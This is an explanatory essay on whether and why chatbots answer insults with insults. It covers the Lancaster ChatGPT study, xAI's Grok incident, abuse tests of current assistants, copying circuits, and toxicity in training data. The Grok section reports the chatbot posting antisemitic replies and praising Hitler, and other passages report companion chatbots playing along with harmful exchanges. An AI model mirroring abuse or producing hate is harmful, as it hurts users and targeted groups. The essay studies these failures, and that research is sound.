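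They also report that less impolite turns followed implied insults in both sets of data, and describe sarcasm as a way ChatGPT dampened conflict. But the people in the car park never heard that sarcasm, so it can't have calmed them.

The most useful variable for distinguishing repeated insults from new ones is how much wording each turn takes from earlier speakers, which the researchers annotated but left out of the published regressions. The printed examples suggest that new wording was common. For instance, the word "speccy", meaning wearing glasses, doesn't appear in the excerpts from the human dispute, though they do include an earlier threat by the real A to C's glasses.

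### Predicting a person's line

The main objection to the study is that it asked ChatGPT to predict an angry driver's most plausible response. If someone asks what Tom would say after Ada calls him a spineless toad, a polite answer may be a bad prediction. Insults in such an answer are part of the prediction of what the character would say, and they don't show how ChatGPT would answer a user who insulted it.

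Tantucci and Culpeper anticipate the objection that ChatGPT was reproducing the human conversation, and say they asked it to respond to each turn instead. But their prompt names the speaker whose line ChatGPT should write. At some points ChatGPT also asked for confirmation that the abusive material was part of an academic project and would harm nobody, so the context contained a reason to treat the task as research.

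This weakens their conclusion that the conversation overrode the model's safeguards. The task was prediction, and the accurate output was often obscene, but ChatGPT used only a third as many impolite words as an accurate prediction would have and replaced many insults with sarcasm. It looks more like post-training still had an effect, even in a task that called for rudeness. Lancaster University's press release, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, goes further than the paper and describes AI systems that "can learn to seek revenge", but the model was writing lines for several people on both sides of the same quarrel.

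The results are still relevant despite the objection. People ask assistants to draft replies to neighbours and former partners, and they use chatbots that play characters. In these uses, the user receives a plausible angry line and may send it. The study is evidence about such uses, though it covers one old model and five disputes. Desmarais reports in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds* that OpenAI identified the model as GPT-4o and said it was no longer available.

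A better way to test for retaliation would be to direct the same abuse at the assistant itself, ask it for help with an ordinary task, and keep its replies in the context. Quan and Chen, whose 2025 study Tantucci and Culpeper cite, came closer to this. They found that ChatGPT 4.0 engaged less with impolite users than with polite ones, but was not openly rude to them.

### The Grok incident

An operator's instructions can make a chatbot's ordinary replies resemble the Lancaster task. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users who mention it on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed posts and published an apology and explanation on 12 July.

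xAI said that a software update had put outdated instructions into Grok's context for about 16 hours. One was to pick up the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the reply. According to the company, this made Grok adhere to earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. xAI also blamed an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another to reply like a human without repeating information already in the post. The company said that it had identified these instructions by experiment and that the underlying language model was not the cause.

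Outsiders could check part of this. The replies were public, so anyone who saw them could compare them with the posts above them, and some users were clearly baiting the bot. xAI also publishes instructions for Grok, so readers could see that the company had recently added a line encouraging well-substantiated politically incorrect claims and that it deleted the line on 8 July. Outsiders could not inspect the software update, see the results of xAI's experiments, or run the bot on the same threads with and without the instruction about tone.

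xAI's explanation is credible for hateful replies in hateful threads. Hateful replies to innocuous posts would count against it, and a published count of both kinds would have tested it. Even if xAI is right, the instruction to match a post's tone was not the only cause. Combined with the instruction not to repeat the post's content, it favours new insults over repeated ones, and the line about giving offence removes a restraint on producing them.

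### Current assistants under abuse

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest to running the missing experiment in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*. In July 2026 they gave eight assistant models harmless tasks in coding, planning, writing and factual questions, in English and Chinese. Over five turns, the scripted user went from a neutral request to frustration, an insult, personal abuse and finally sustained abuse. Each model's own replies stayed in the context. Each model went through 48 conversations, and three other language models labelled the replies.

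The table shows the replies to the last and most abusive message. A reply that "ends the conversation" offers no way to resume. One that "steps back" stops or pauses but does not close the conversation for good. The last three columns can overlap with these categories and with each other.

| Model | Ends the conversation | Steps back | Says that help is still available | Works on the task | Objects to the user's tone |
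|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 65% | 100% | 17% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88% | 100% | 15% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 25% | 52% | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 25% | 31% | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 6% | 83% | 79% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 23% | 44% | 25% | 23% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 29% | 100% | 92% | 75% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27% | 35% | 50% | 33% | 38% |

The models differ greatly in what they do instead of quarrelling. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended half of its conversations, usually with a brief statement that it would leave things there, and never mentioned the user's tone. Grok 4.5 nearly always continued the work. The two Claude models offered help in every reply but seldom gave any in the same reply. Human coders confirmed the labels for ended conversations more reliably than those for stepping back, so the second column is less trustworthy than the first.

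Almost all of the endings came on the last turn, in 62 of 384 replies, compared with 4 on the turn before and none earlier. A test that stopped after the first insult would have missed them. In a smaller comparison on two of the tasks, 1 of 64 conversations ended that way when the user stayed frustrated but never became personal, compared with 11 of 96 when the user was abusive. The two sets of messages also differed in other ways, so the insults may not account for the whole gap.

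Guey and colleagues did not label returned insults, so a reply that steps back could also contain a sarcastic remark that the table would not show. All 48 final replies explicitly offered help, so the Claude models and Grok 4.5 probably did not retaliate often, but this doesn't establish a rate. The researchers have published all 2,240 replies, so someone could count the insults.

Conversations with real people support the same conclusion, at least for chatbots with a civil purpose. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots discussed online behaviour with people who had posted toxic comments. The researchers collected 553 conversations and read 150 closely. Some participants tried to manipulate or demean the bots, which never responded with anger or frustration. But half the conversations had three or fewer messages from each side, so most were too short to resemble the sustained abuse in the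 laboratory test.

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, behave differently. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) used OpenAI's moderation classifier to find harmful turns in conversations with them. Users started most of the harmful exchanges. The chatbots then "played along" in 45 to 70% of cases, depending on the type of harm, and rarely refused or changed the subject. The types include sexual content as well as harassment and hate, so the range doesn't show how often the chatbots returned insults. The result is closer to Baheti and colleagues' Reddit finding that chatbots joined in more often than they resisted.

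#### When the first reply is clean

A harmless first reply is weak evidence that later ones will be harmless. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations for cases in which the first reply broke no rule but a later one did. They found 229, each two to five turns long, and had 16 newer models write their own replies at every turn. Grok 4.7, the best of them, broke at least one rule in 39% of these conversations, compared with 32% in a separate test on opening messages. Part of the increase is due to longer conversations giving a model more chances to break a rule.

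The rules cover flattery, false intimacy, hiding that the speaker is an AI, and similar behaviour, but not insults. The collection also excludes conversations flagged as toxic, so it is poorly suited to studying exchanges of insults. The researchers chose conversations in which ChatGPT had failed, so the 39% figure is not the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong. The same design would work well for studying insults in unfiltered conversations.

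### How often users insult a chatbot

Insults from users are rare per message, although many users have sent at least one. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations from 2023 for patterns such as "you are useless". Most of the matches were false alarms, for example quoted text or fiction, so they had a language model check a sample from each category. Multiplying the share of messages that matched by the share of matches that were real gives an estimate for each kind of hostility toward the assistant:

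| Kind of hostility | User messages that matched | Matches that were real | Estimated share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.086% | 30.0% | 0.026% |
| Profanity | 0.79% | 11.5% | 0.091% |
| Threat | 0.023% | 49.3% | 0.011% |

That is about one recognisable insult in 3,900 messages, and one hostile message of any of these kinds in roughly 800. The patterns missed insults worded in other ways, so the true rates are higher. Zeng and colleagues' main figure is larger, at 0.90% of user messages, mainly because they also count attempts to override a model's safeguards and pressure for sexual content. The conversations come from a website where people try out and compare models, and its visitors may be more provocative than ordinary users or care less about getting an answer.

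Hostile wording in a user's message is usually not aimed at the assistant. Zeng and colleagues checked 223 messages that a moderation classifier, but not their own patterns, had flagged as harassment or hate. Only 8.1% targeted the assistant, and most of the others asked it to write toxic text about someone else. A chatbot in general use may therefore have more occasions to join in a user's abuse of others than to return an insult.

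Surveys count people instead of messages, and their results vary widely. heise online's *Men insult AI bots* reports that 9% of men and 3% of women in Germany insult AI bots. Talker Research's *48 of americans think you should speak politely to ai* describes a poll of 2,000 people in which 7% said they sometimes swear at AI or are abrupt with it. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports that nearly 70% of users admitted to having sworn at a chatbot in frustration. That figure includes people who swore only once, so it should be higher than a count of people who do so habitually.

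The company Searchable analysed millions of anonymous messages that Americans sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026, and found that about a third of users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot. 葉 (2026) reports in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* that 52% of the hostile messages followed a failure by the chatbot, such as an ignored instruction, a wrong answer or a misunderstanding, and another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture. Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has forbidden sustained and needless abuse of Claude.

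A third of users and one message in 800 are compatible. If every message had the same 0.128% chance of being hostile, the number of messages n after which a third of users had sent at least one would satisfy

1 − (1 − 0.00128)ⁿ = 1/3, so n ≈ 317,

or less than one message a day for a year. Real hostility is not spread so evenly. In Zeng and colleagues' data, a hostile message multiplied the odds that the user's next message would also be hostile by about 27. In conversations that lasted at least twelve turns, the share of user messages that matched the patterns for insults, profanity, threats or identity attacks rose from 0.53% on the second turn to 1.25% on the twelfth. An assistant that has just received an insult is therefore much more likely than usual to receive another, with the earlier one still in its context.

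## Why would an insult in the context make another more likely?

An insult in the context can make another more likely in two ways. The model can copy the insult, and it can also treat the insult as a sign of a hostile text, which is likely to contain other insults. Researchers have documented copying in detail for general text, and they have good but less direct evidence that models infer what kind of text they are continuing. Nobody seems to have separated the two effects for insults.

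### Copying the words

Current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token's position, and each layer adds to those numbers. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and neurons then process each position separately.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines a pair of attention heads that together copy patterns. Suppose the script contains Ada's line, "You spineless toad, you sold the house," followed by Tom's name and his first word, "You". Each word is again one token.

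1. In an early layer, one head writes into each position which token came just before it. The position of "spineless" now holds a record of "You", and the position of "toad" holds a record of "spineless".
2. In a later layer, at Tom's "You", the induction head finds the position whose record matches the current token. That is the position of "spineless".
3. The induction head copies "spineless" to the current position and raises its score as the next token.
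4. If the program picks "spineless", the same steps raise the score of "toad".

Adding x to a token's score multiplies its odds by eˣ. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without copying, "spineless" follows "You" with probability 0.001 and "toad" follows "spineless" with probability 0.01. If the head adds 4 to the score for "spineless" and 5 to the score for "toad", these probabilities rise to about 0.05 and 0.6. If the probability of "You" is 0.2, the chance that Tom's reply opens with "You spineless toad" rises from two in a million to about six in a thousand.

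These steps work the same way for any word, not just insults. Ada's second "you" comes before "sold", so a head that ignores the capital letter would also raise the probability of "sold", and Tom might say "You sold it first." The induction head makes the insult more likely only after Tom has said "You", so it doesn't explain why he would start one.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer and found this arrangement directly in its weights. They also built a simplified version whose training they could describe with 19 numbers. Three of these numbers were enough to form an induction head: one for attending to the previous item, one for finding the match and one for outputting the result.

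Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running a model on repeated sequences of random tokens, so the copying cannot come from phrases memorised in training. A model can therefore copy an insult that somebody has just made up. When the researchers disabled these heads in small models, earlier context helped the models much less. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

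Larger models also spread copying over many heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that disabling the five strongest induction heads in each of several models removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain in predicting a repeated block of random tokens. Disabling a handful of heads would probably not stop a large model from repeating insults either.

### Copying the meaning

Many insults are longer than one token, and a model may split even a single word like "spineless" into several. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words or concepts, separate from those that copy tokens. They identified these heads by looking for ones that raised the probability of a word's second token before the model had reached its first. Token-copying heads attend to the next token in the earlier passage, while concept-copying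 heads attend to the end of the next word, where a model tends to store the whole word's meaning.

When its token-copying heads were disabled, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words and give synonyms. When its concept-copying heads were disabled instead, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. It could copy ordinary English words in either case. The results were similar in two other models and less clear in a fourth, Pythia-6.9b.

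With 32 token-copying heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have copied. For example, "my comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines", and "in many cases" became "many times". Under the same treatment, Llama-3-8b rewrote a short computer program in a different form with the same purpose.

If concept-copying heads work the same way on insults, they could turn "spineless toad" into "gutless frog", so a high share of new insults would not prove that copying was unimportant.

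Individual neurons also contribute to repetition. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) took 1,000 texts in which a model had started to repeat itself. They compared each neuron's activity in the 30 tokens before and after that point, and gave the name "repetition neurons" to those whose activity increased most. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of these were in the later layers.

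The researchers then gave the model ten examples and asked it to recognise patterns such as the one in "XHXH". Switching off repetition neurons in the last layers reduced the share of patterns it recognised by up to 60%. Switching off three or more induction heads had a similar or larger effect. But switching off repetition neurons in the middle layers made the model's writing less repetitive with little loss of performance on the task. Doan and colleagues hypothesise that induction heads detect a pattern and repetition neurons then make the output follow it.

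### Inferring the kind of text

To predict text well, a model has to identify what kind of text it is continuing. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that models infer a hidden property of the whole document from its opening and use that property to predict the next token. They supported this with a mathematical argument and with models trained on a small artificial dataset.

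An invented example shows how this applies to insults. Suppose 2% of documents are hostile. An insult occurs in the opening passage of 60% of the hostile documents and 1% of the rest. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a document with an insult in its opening is hostile is

p(hostile | insult) = (0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.0120 / 0.0218 ≈ 0.55.

Suppose 2% of documents are of a kind in which each passage has a 60% chance of containing an insult, and in all other documents the chance is 1%. An insult in the opening passage raises the probability that the document is of the first kind from 2% to about 55%. The chance of an insult in the next passage therefore rises from 2.2%, before the model had read anything, to about 33% (0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.01).

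"Spineless toad" is evidence that a document is hostile, and a hostile document may go on to include "drunken leech", "brainless cow" or any other insult. A model that makes this inference will therefore predict new insults as well as repeated ones. It can also favour the old wording, because people who are quarrelling often repeat each other's insults. Copying heads may be part of how a model makes such a prediction, so copying and inference are compatible explanations.

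The words for a new insult have to come from the model's weights. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found neurons in a medium-sized GPT-2 that each promote a family of related words when active. One promotes "idiots", "stupid" and "smug", and another "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". Subtracting one profanity-promoting neuron's contribution from the last layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts chosen to provoke very toxic text. If an insult in the context activates such a neuron, a group of other insults becomes more likely at once. The experiment confirmed what the neuron promotes but didn't test whether an insult activates it.

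#### Evidence for inference

A web address is a cleaner test than an insult because it indicates the kind of text but contains no rude words to copy. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) sampled 4,096 texts from each of two base models, with and without "en.wikipedia.org" in front. The address lowered the average toxicity score in both models, but by more in the model that had seen such addresses before its training documents than in the ordinary one. CTRL's Wikipedia marker had a similar effect when there was no other text in the context. These results show that a sign of civil text can reduce toxicity, and a sign of hostile text plausibly increases it.

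Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the Bayesian account on an assistant model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The context contained up to 128 questions with answers that fitted a persona, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. The researchers measured how probable a fitting answer to the next question was. In their equation, the log odds of the persona are the sum of two terms:

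log odds after the context = log odds before it + log(how much better the persona predicts the context than the alternative does)

For the invented documents above, this is ln(0.02/0.98) + ln(0.60/0.01) = −3.89 + 4.09 = 0.20, which is again a probability of 55%. In the version Bigelow and colleagues fitted, the evidence from N examples grows as N raised to a power below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. That version's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on data left out of the fit.

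"Yes" fitted the persona for half the questions and "No" for the other half, so copying the previous answer couldn't explain this result. The model had to use something the answers had in common. The close fit doesn't show that the network applies Bayes' rule internally, since other processes could produce the same curve.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate copying from inference. They arranged 16 ordinary nouns in either a grid or a ring and gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences that moved from neighbour to neighbour. The model could predict the next noun by copying pairs it had already seen, or by inferring the layout, in which case it would represent that layout internally. After the model read a mixture of both kinds of sequence, the researchers found both layouts in separate parts of its internal state. When they transplanted the internal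 state from a grid sequence into a ring sequence, the predictions shifted almost completely to the grid.

The shift included word pairs that had never occurred in the ring sequence, which the researchers treat as evidence against pure copying. But the grid has only 24 links and the sequences were 1,400 tokens long, so the transplanted state could have carried pairs copied from the grid sequence. Better evidence is that one fixed adjustment, averaged over other sequences, produced about 45% of the shift. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inference operate in parallel. Andy Arditi had argued that induction heads fully explain this kind of task, so it is still unsettled whether copying alone is enough, even for neutral nouns.

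### When the model's own insult enters the context

If the model writes "drunken leech" in Tom's line, the phrase becomes part of the context. The model can then copy it in his next line, as it can Ada's "spineless toad", and the insult is further evidence that the scene is hostile. An insult that the model sampled by chance can therefore make later ones more likely.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this effect for whole sentences. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times in the context of a 750-million-parameter model and recorded the probability of each token in each repetition. After a single earlier occurrence, more than 90% of the tokens became more probable. Further repetitions raised the probabilities until they levelled off. The effect was stronger for sentences that the model already found likely, and much weaker for strings of random words.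 A model should therefore repeat a stock insult more readily than an unusual one, although the researchers did not test insults.

Larger models behave similarly. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating a sentence ten times made it significantly more probable in every model tested, and repeating a single token was enough to start the loop. According to *Penalty Decoding* (2023), the loop is strongest when the program always picks the most probable token, and random sampling weakens it. Lee and colleagues give an example in which GPT-2 completed "You are such a piece of" with an obscenity and then repeated the whole insult.

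Conversations differ from such loops because other people's messages come between the model's replies. Li, Li and colleagues (*What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, 2026) studied how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer in conversations about tasks such as programming, mathematics and summarising. They kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

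This small average improvement is the net result of large changes in both directions. On pass/fail tasks, the replacement turned 50.9% of failures into successes and 14.7% of successes into failures. It helped with choosing the right software commands but hurt programming. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because repeated runs of the same replacement sometimes gave different results. In a smaller sample, the researchers also padded the neutral replies to the length of the originals. The improvement was almost the same, 0.068 compared with 0.069, so a shorter context doesn't explain it.

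One study replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly, and found that 57.6% of the replacements made no difference, 31.5% helped and 10.8% hurt. How close a reply was to the end of the conversation had almost no bearing on its effect. An insult from several turns ago might therefore matter as much as a recent one, but the study measured task success, not insults. Researchers could apply the same method to insults by replacing the assistant's first insulting reply with a neutral one, keeping the user's messages, and counting the insults that follow.

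Measuring whether one insult makes another more likely requires counting every insult. Suppose each of the ten lines in a scene has a 2% chance of containing an insult until the first one appears, and a 20% chance afterwards. An average scene then contains 0.35 insulting lines, compared with 0.20 if the chance had stayed at 2%. But the share of scenes with at least one insult is 18% in both cases, because the effect begins only after the first insult. A measure that only records whether a scene contains an insult would therefore miss the effect.

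### What post-training changes

Post-training can weaken inference by lowering the model's starting probability of hostile text. The table repeats the invented example with the original starting probability of 2% and with 0.1%, assuming that each insulting passage is independent evidence.

| Insulting passages so far | Probability of hostile text, starting from 2% | Probability of hostile text, starting from 0.1% |
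|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 55% | 6% |
| 2 | 99% | 78% |
| 3 | More than 99.9% | 99.5% |

With the lower starting point, one insult has little effect, but three are nearly as convincing as before. Real models probably shift more slowly, because Bigelow and colleagues found that each example adds less evidence than the one before.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. When an assistant model reads text written in another role, it predicts the text poorly at first, but its predictions improve as it reads and approach those of a model given a description of the role at the start. The paper speculates that the model begins with a strong expectation of text by the Assistant character and gradually abandons it.

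Post-training can also change how a model responds to obvious hostility. An assistant can detect that a user is abusive and still answer calmly, as most current assistants seem to do.

Copying is harder to train away because an assistant needs it to quote a document or get a name right, but developers can discourage particular kinds of repetition. Xu and colleagues trained their model further on artificially repeated sentences and penalized it for continuing the pattern. The model then repeated itself less, without becoming worse at predicting ordinary text.

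Lee and colleagues compared GPT-2 before and after direct preference optimization, a post-training method that takes pairs of continuations and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the weights barely changed, including those in the attention heads and in the neurons that promote insults. The researchers concluded that the model could still write toxic text but had learned to avoid activating these neurons.

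Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) corrected part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. They used the same training method on four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and average toxicity scores fell from about 0.5 to between 0.19 and 0.25. Lower activation of toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5 to 24% of the reduction, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts in activation across all the neurons, including some that promote the opposite of toxic language. But the weights hardly changed in either study, so the circuits for copying an insult are probably still there after this kind of training.

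### Tests on toxic text

Induction heads, concept-copying heads and repetition neurons probably help models repeat insults, but this is inferred from how they handle other text. No published experiment appears to have disabled or traced any of them while a model responds to an insult, even though induction heads are among the best-studied parts of language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, uses induction heads as a case study in three chapters.

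In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) searched GPT-2 small for connections whose removal would make toxic text less likely. Cutting 12 of the model's 11,611 connections reduced the average toxicity of its continuations of toxic prompts by 28%. For the prompts that had produced the most toxic output, the average toxicity score fell from 0.94 to 0.57. The researchers did not establish what the 12 connections do, so some may help copy toxic language from the context while others help produce rude words regardless of the context.

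*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) ranked the attention heads in Mistral-7B by how closely their output matched a list of toxic words, then reversed the contribution of the top 32. The number of toxic continuations fell to 66% of its original level on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and to 49% on a second set. Reversing 32 randomly chosen heads instead gave 113% and 95%. This shows that particular heads contribute to toxic output, but the ranking doesn't reveal why a head promotes those words. A head that promotes "toad" because Ada has just said it could rank as high as one that promotes "toad" in any quarrel.

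## What insulting text do web pages and scripts put into training data?

A model can copy an insult from its context, but it has to learn the words for a new one from its training data. Web pages contain many insults. OpenWebText is a collection of web pages that developers have used to train several models, and researchers have classified 2% to 16% of its documents as toxic, depending on their method. Scripts contain insults too, because writers need conflict, but developers who trained models on scripts have mostly reported impressions instead of counts. Neither the counts nor the impressions show where a particular insult in a model's output came from.

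### The web pages behind GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a private collection of about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenWebText, the source of the RealToxicityPrompts prompts, is an open replica of about the same size. Gehman and colleagues scored the documents in both collections with Perspective API. In WebText, 4.3% of documents (roughly 340,000 pages) scored 0.5 or higher, compared with 2.1% (roughly 170,000 pages) in OpenWebText.

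The figure for WebText is surprisingly high given that OpenAI tried to keep such pages out by ignoring links from a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits (Reddit communities). Gehman and colleagues describe both rates as in line with an earlier estimate that 0.1 to 3% of online content is abusive, although 4.3% is above that range.

Perspective API's other labels give a less tidy picture:

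| Label | Share of WebText at 0.5 or higher | Share of OpenWebText at 0.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Severe toxicity | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| Insult | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Profanity | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Identity attack | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Threat | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Flirtation | 4.3% | 7.9% |

The insult label covers any insulting, inflammatory or negative comment about a person or group, so a harsh review of an actor's performance might count. WebText has more insults than the replica but fewer threats and identity attacks.

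WebText's figures are also oddly uniform. Severe toxicity and flirtation appear almost equally common, even though they are very different. This may be because a block of unusual pages scores high on every label. If so, 5.0% overstates the share of pages with insults, and WebText might not be twice as toxic as its replica.

#### Where the pages came from

WebText has no record of the pages' addresses, so Gehman and colleagues had to identify pages by their text. They broke every document into overlapping strings of five characters and compared the sets. If A and B are the sets for two documents, the documents counted as near-duplicates when

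(number of strings in both A and B) / (number of strings in A or B) ≥ 0.9.

At least 2.3 million WebText documents, about 29%, had a near-duplicate in OpenWebText, whose web addresses are known. The researchers used those addresses to find where Reddit users had posted the links. At least 63,000 of the shared documents had appeared in subreddits that Reddit later banned or quarantined (restricted access to). About 40,000 came from r/The\_Donald and 4,000 from r/WhiteRights. These are minimum figures because the researchers could not look up the other 71% of WebText.

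About 3% of the documents in OpenWebText were web pages that members of banned or quarantined subreddits had linked to, not the members' own comments. These pages were toxic more often than the rest of the collection. The sites that supplied the most pages to OpenWebText were mostly news sites. Less reliable news sites had a larger share of toxic pages, with a rank correlation of −0.35 between reliability and toxicity.

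The writer of a toxic page may not endorse the insults in it. On one page from r/The\_Donald, with a toxicity score of 0.84, the writer calls Melania Trump stupid and mocks her accent, apparently imitating political opponents to accuse them of misogyny. Training on the page still gives a model practice in predicting the insult, as well as the complaint about it.

### One corpus, several rates

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's in My Big Data?*, compared ten corpora using two other methods. The first was a classifier trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter. They ran it on each sentence and counted a document as toxic if it flagged at least one. The second was a list of possibly offensive words, and a document counted as toxic if it contained any of them. The table shows five of the corpora.

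| Corpus | Contents | Median length in tokens | Documents with a flagged sentence | Documents with a listed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Pages linked from Reddit | 634 | 16.5% | 13.8% |
| C4 | Filtered web pages | 227 | 5.75% | 0.01% |
| The Pile | Web pages, books, papers, code | 361 | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| RedPajama | Web pages, books, papers, code | 514 | 10.3% | 7.9% |
| S2ORC | Academic papers | 4,538 | 10.5% | 16.6% |

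OpenWebText is the same corpus in which Gehman and colleagues found 2.1% of documents toxic. The classifiers differ, and so does the rule for counting a document as toxic. One nasty sentence in a long article may hardly change the score of the whole article, but under the newer rule it is enough to count the article as toxic.

That rule also makes corpora with longer documents look worse, just as extra continuations raise a toxicity probability. The same calculation as before gives the chance p that the classifier flags a single sentence. At 21 tokens to a sentence, the median document has about 30 sentences in OpenWebText and 11 in C4, so

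OpenWebText: p = 1 − (1 − 0.1647)^(1/30) ≈ 0.6%

C4: p = 1 − (1 − 0.0575)^(1/11) ≈ 0.5%.

OpenWebText has almost three times C4's share of toxic documents, but its share of toxic sentences is only slightly higher. This suggests that document length accounts for most of the gap, though the estimate is rough because documents vary in length and toxic sentences tend to occur together.

The academic papers show the same effect. A larger share of the papers than of the OpenWebText pages contain a listed word, but this is because the papers are much longer. Per million tokens, the papers have about 134 possibly offensive words that don't refer to minorities, compared with 458 in OpenWebText.

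#### Why C4 looks almost clean

C4's developers removed pages containing words from their own list. Searching C4 for offensive words therefore mostly tests whether that filter worked, and the 0.01% figure shows that it did. Elazar and colleagues found only 47 uses of listed words that don't refer to minorities in C4's 154 billion tokens. OpenWebText has about a twentieth as much text but contains 3.55 million such uses.

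C4 still contained 158,000 possibly offensive mentions of minorities, presumably because the developers' list lacked those words. The classifier flagged 5.75% of C4's documents, or about 21 million. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the classifier picked up subtler toxicity that a word list can't catch. Some of the 21 million must be false alarms, so the real share of documents with an insult could be well below 5.75%, but it is very unlikely to be as low as 0.01%.

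#### More recent models

These corpora date from 2023 or earlier, and newer models may have been trained on a different mixture. Auditing a corpus is cheap for anyone with access to it. Elazar and colleagues ran their classifier over all of C4 in a little over three hours, at an estimated cost of $31. But they note that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 revealed little about the sources, size or contents of their training data. Audits of open corpora are therefore at best indirect evidence of what such models were trained on.

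### Fiction and the use of scripts

Fiction may be more toxic than web text. Gehman and colleagues scored 100,000 random sentences from the collection of about 7,000 books used to train GPT-1, and 9.1% were toxic. The estimate for sentences in OpenWebText is much lower, at 0.6%, although it comes from a different classifier. GPT-1 also wrote toxic text more often than the other models they tested, and Gehman and colleagues suggest the books may be the reason.

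However, the 9.1% counts toxic sentences, and not all of them are insults. Gehman and colleagues print two examples. In one, a character shouts at another that he is a mutt and the runt of the litter. The other describes the look in a rapist's eyes.

Scripts leave out most of the narration and keep the dialogue, which is where fictional insults usually are. Screenwriters often start from a log line, a one- or two-sentence summary of the story that typically includes a hero, an opponent and a conflict or goal. A couple quarrelling about selling their house makes a better scene than a couple who agree, so quarrels probably take up more of a script than of most people's lives.

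Developers want scripts for their dialogue, in which people take turns and each line responds to the one before. News articles aren't written as exchanges, and their language is less like speech. Film subtitles are also available in large numbers, and general-purpose corpora such as the Pile include some.

Subtitles generally don't identify the speaker, so developers use a program to guess where each person's turn begins and ends. Suppose Ada says "You spineless toad" and then "You drunken leech", and the program treats the second line as Tom's reply. A chatbot trained on that pair learns to answer one insult with another, even though Tom said nothing. How often this happens would depend on how well the program separates turns in heated scenes.

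### Chatbots trained on film subtitles

*Improbotics* (Mathewson and Mirowski, 2018) describes an improvised theatre show in which some actors speak lines that a chatbot sends to their headphones. Mathewson and Mirowski chose film subtitles as the chatbot's training data because subtitles were public, unlike theatre and film scripts, because their language was informal and realistic, and because improvisers take much of their inspiration from films and television.

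They also found that the subtitles had "strong biases" toward offensive or dated references, which they attribute to the age of many of the films, some more than fifty years old. This problem differs from a modern screenwriter's deliberate insults because a word that audiences accepted in 1950 can be a slur today, and a current word list may omit old-fashioned slurs.

A human operator filtered the chatbot's lines. The chatbot produced ten possible lines, the four most probable appeared on a screen, and the operator chose which of them the actor would hear or rejected them all. Mathewson and Mirowski considered this supervision necessary to keep the system from being "immediately offensive", but they don't report how many lines the operator rejected for that reason, so we don't know how much milder the lines the audience heard were than those the chatbot wrote.

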